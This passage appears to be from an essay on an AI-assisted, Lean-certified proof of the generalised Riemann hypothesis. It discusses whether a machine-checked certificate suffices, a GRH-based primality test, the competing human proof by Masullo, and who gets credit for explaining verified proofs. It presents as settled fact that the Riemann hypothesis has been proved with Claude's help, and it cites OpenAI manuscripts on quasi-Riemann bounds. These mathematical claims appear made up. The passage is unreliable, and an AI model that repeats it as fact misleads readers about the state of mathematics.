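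### Whether a certificate is enough

For many purposes, the certificate is enough. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the generalised hypothesis, and those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption. One of them justifies a quick test for whether a number *n* is prime, which a programmer can use without knowing why the hypothesis is true. If *n* is odd and not prime, trying the numbers up to 2(ln *n*)² will reveal this for at least one of them. For a number with 100 digits, that means trying at most about 106,000 numbers.

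He adds that even the best journals contain papers that are wrong, and that mathematicians trust a proof that compiles at least as much as one that has passed the strictest peer review. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced that Alessandro Masullo had proposed a proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Hadari and Koberda report that readers later used AI to find possible problems in it. If one of those problems is fatal, the programmer cannot rely on Masullo's proof, however clearly it is written.

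Mathematicians usually want to use the ideas in a proof as well as its conclusion. Hadari and Koberda point out that once Lean's supporters had certified the proof, mathematicians could justify accepting the theorem, but they still had to explain why the argument works and where else its ideas might lead. The mathematician Hector Pasten, quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, made a similar point. He expected that a proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics if it was both correct and understood. A certificate alone can't do that, because mathematicians can't learn from it how to translate a new problem.

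One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) proves a similar result with a much weaker bound, 599/600. The certified proof supersedes both bounds, so any further study of these papers will be for their methods.

Even if a verified proof should be explained, it is still unsettled who should explain it. Computational Complexity observes that people now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way others can follow. If they get the credit once Lean has verified the proof, they have less reason to do the slow work of explaining it. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, but someone else may do so first. It would be reasonable to accept the theorem now and treat an explanation of the inequality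 as a separate discovery, just as mathematicians credit Zwegers for explaining functions that Ramanujan had found.
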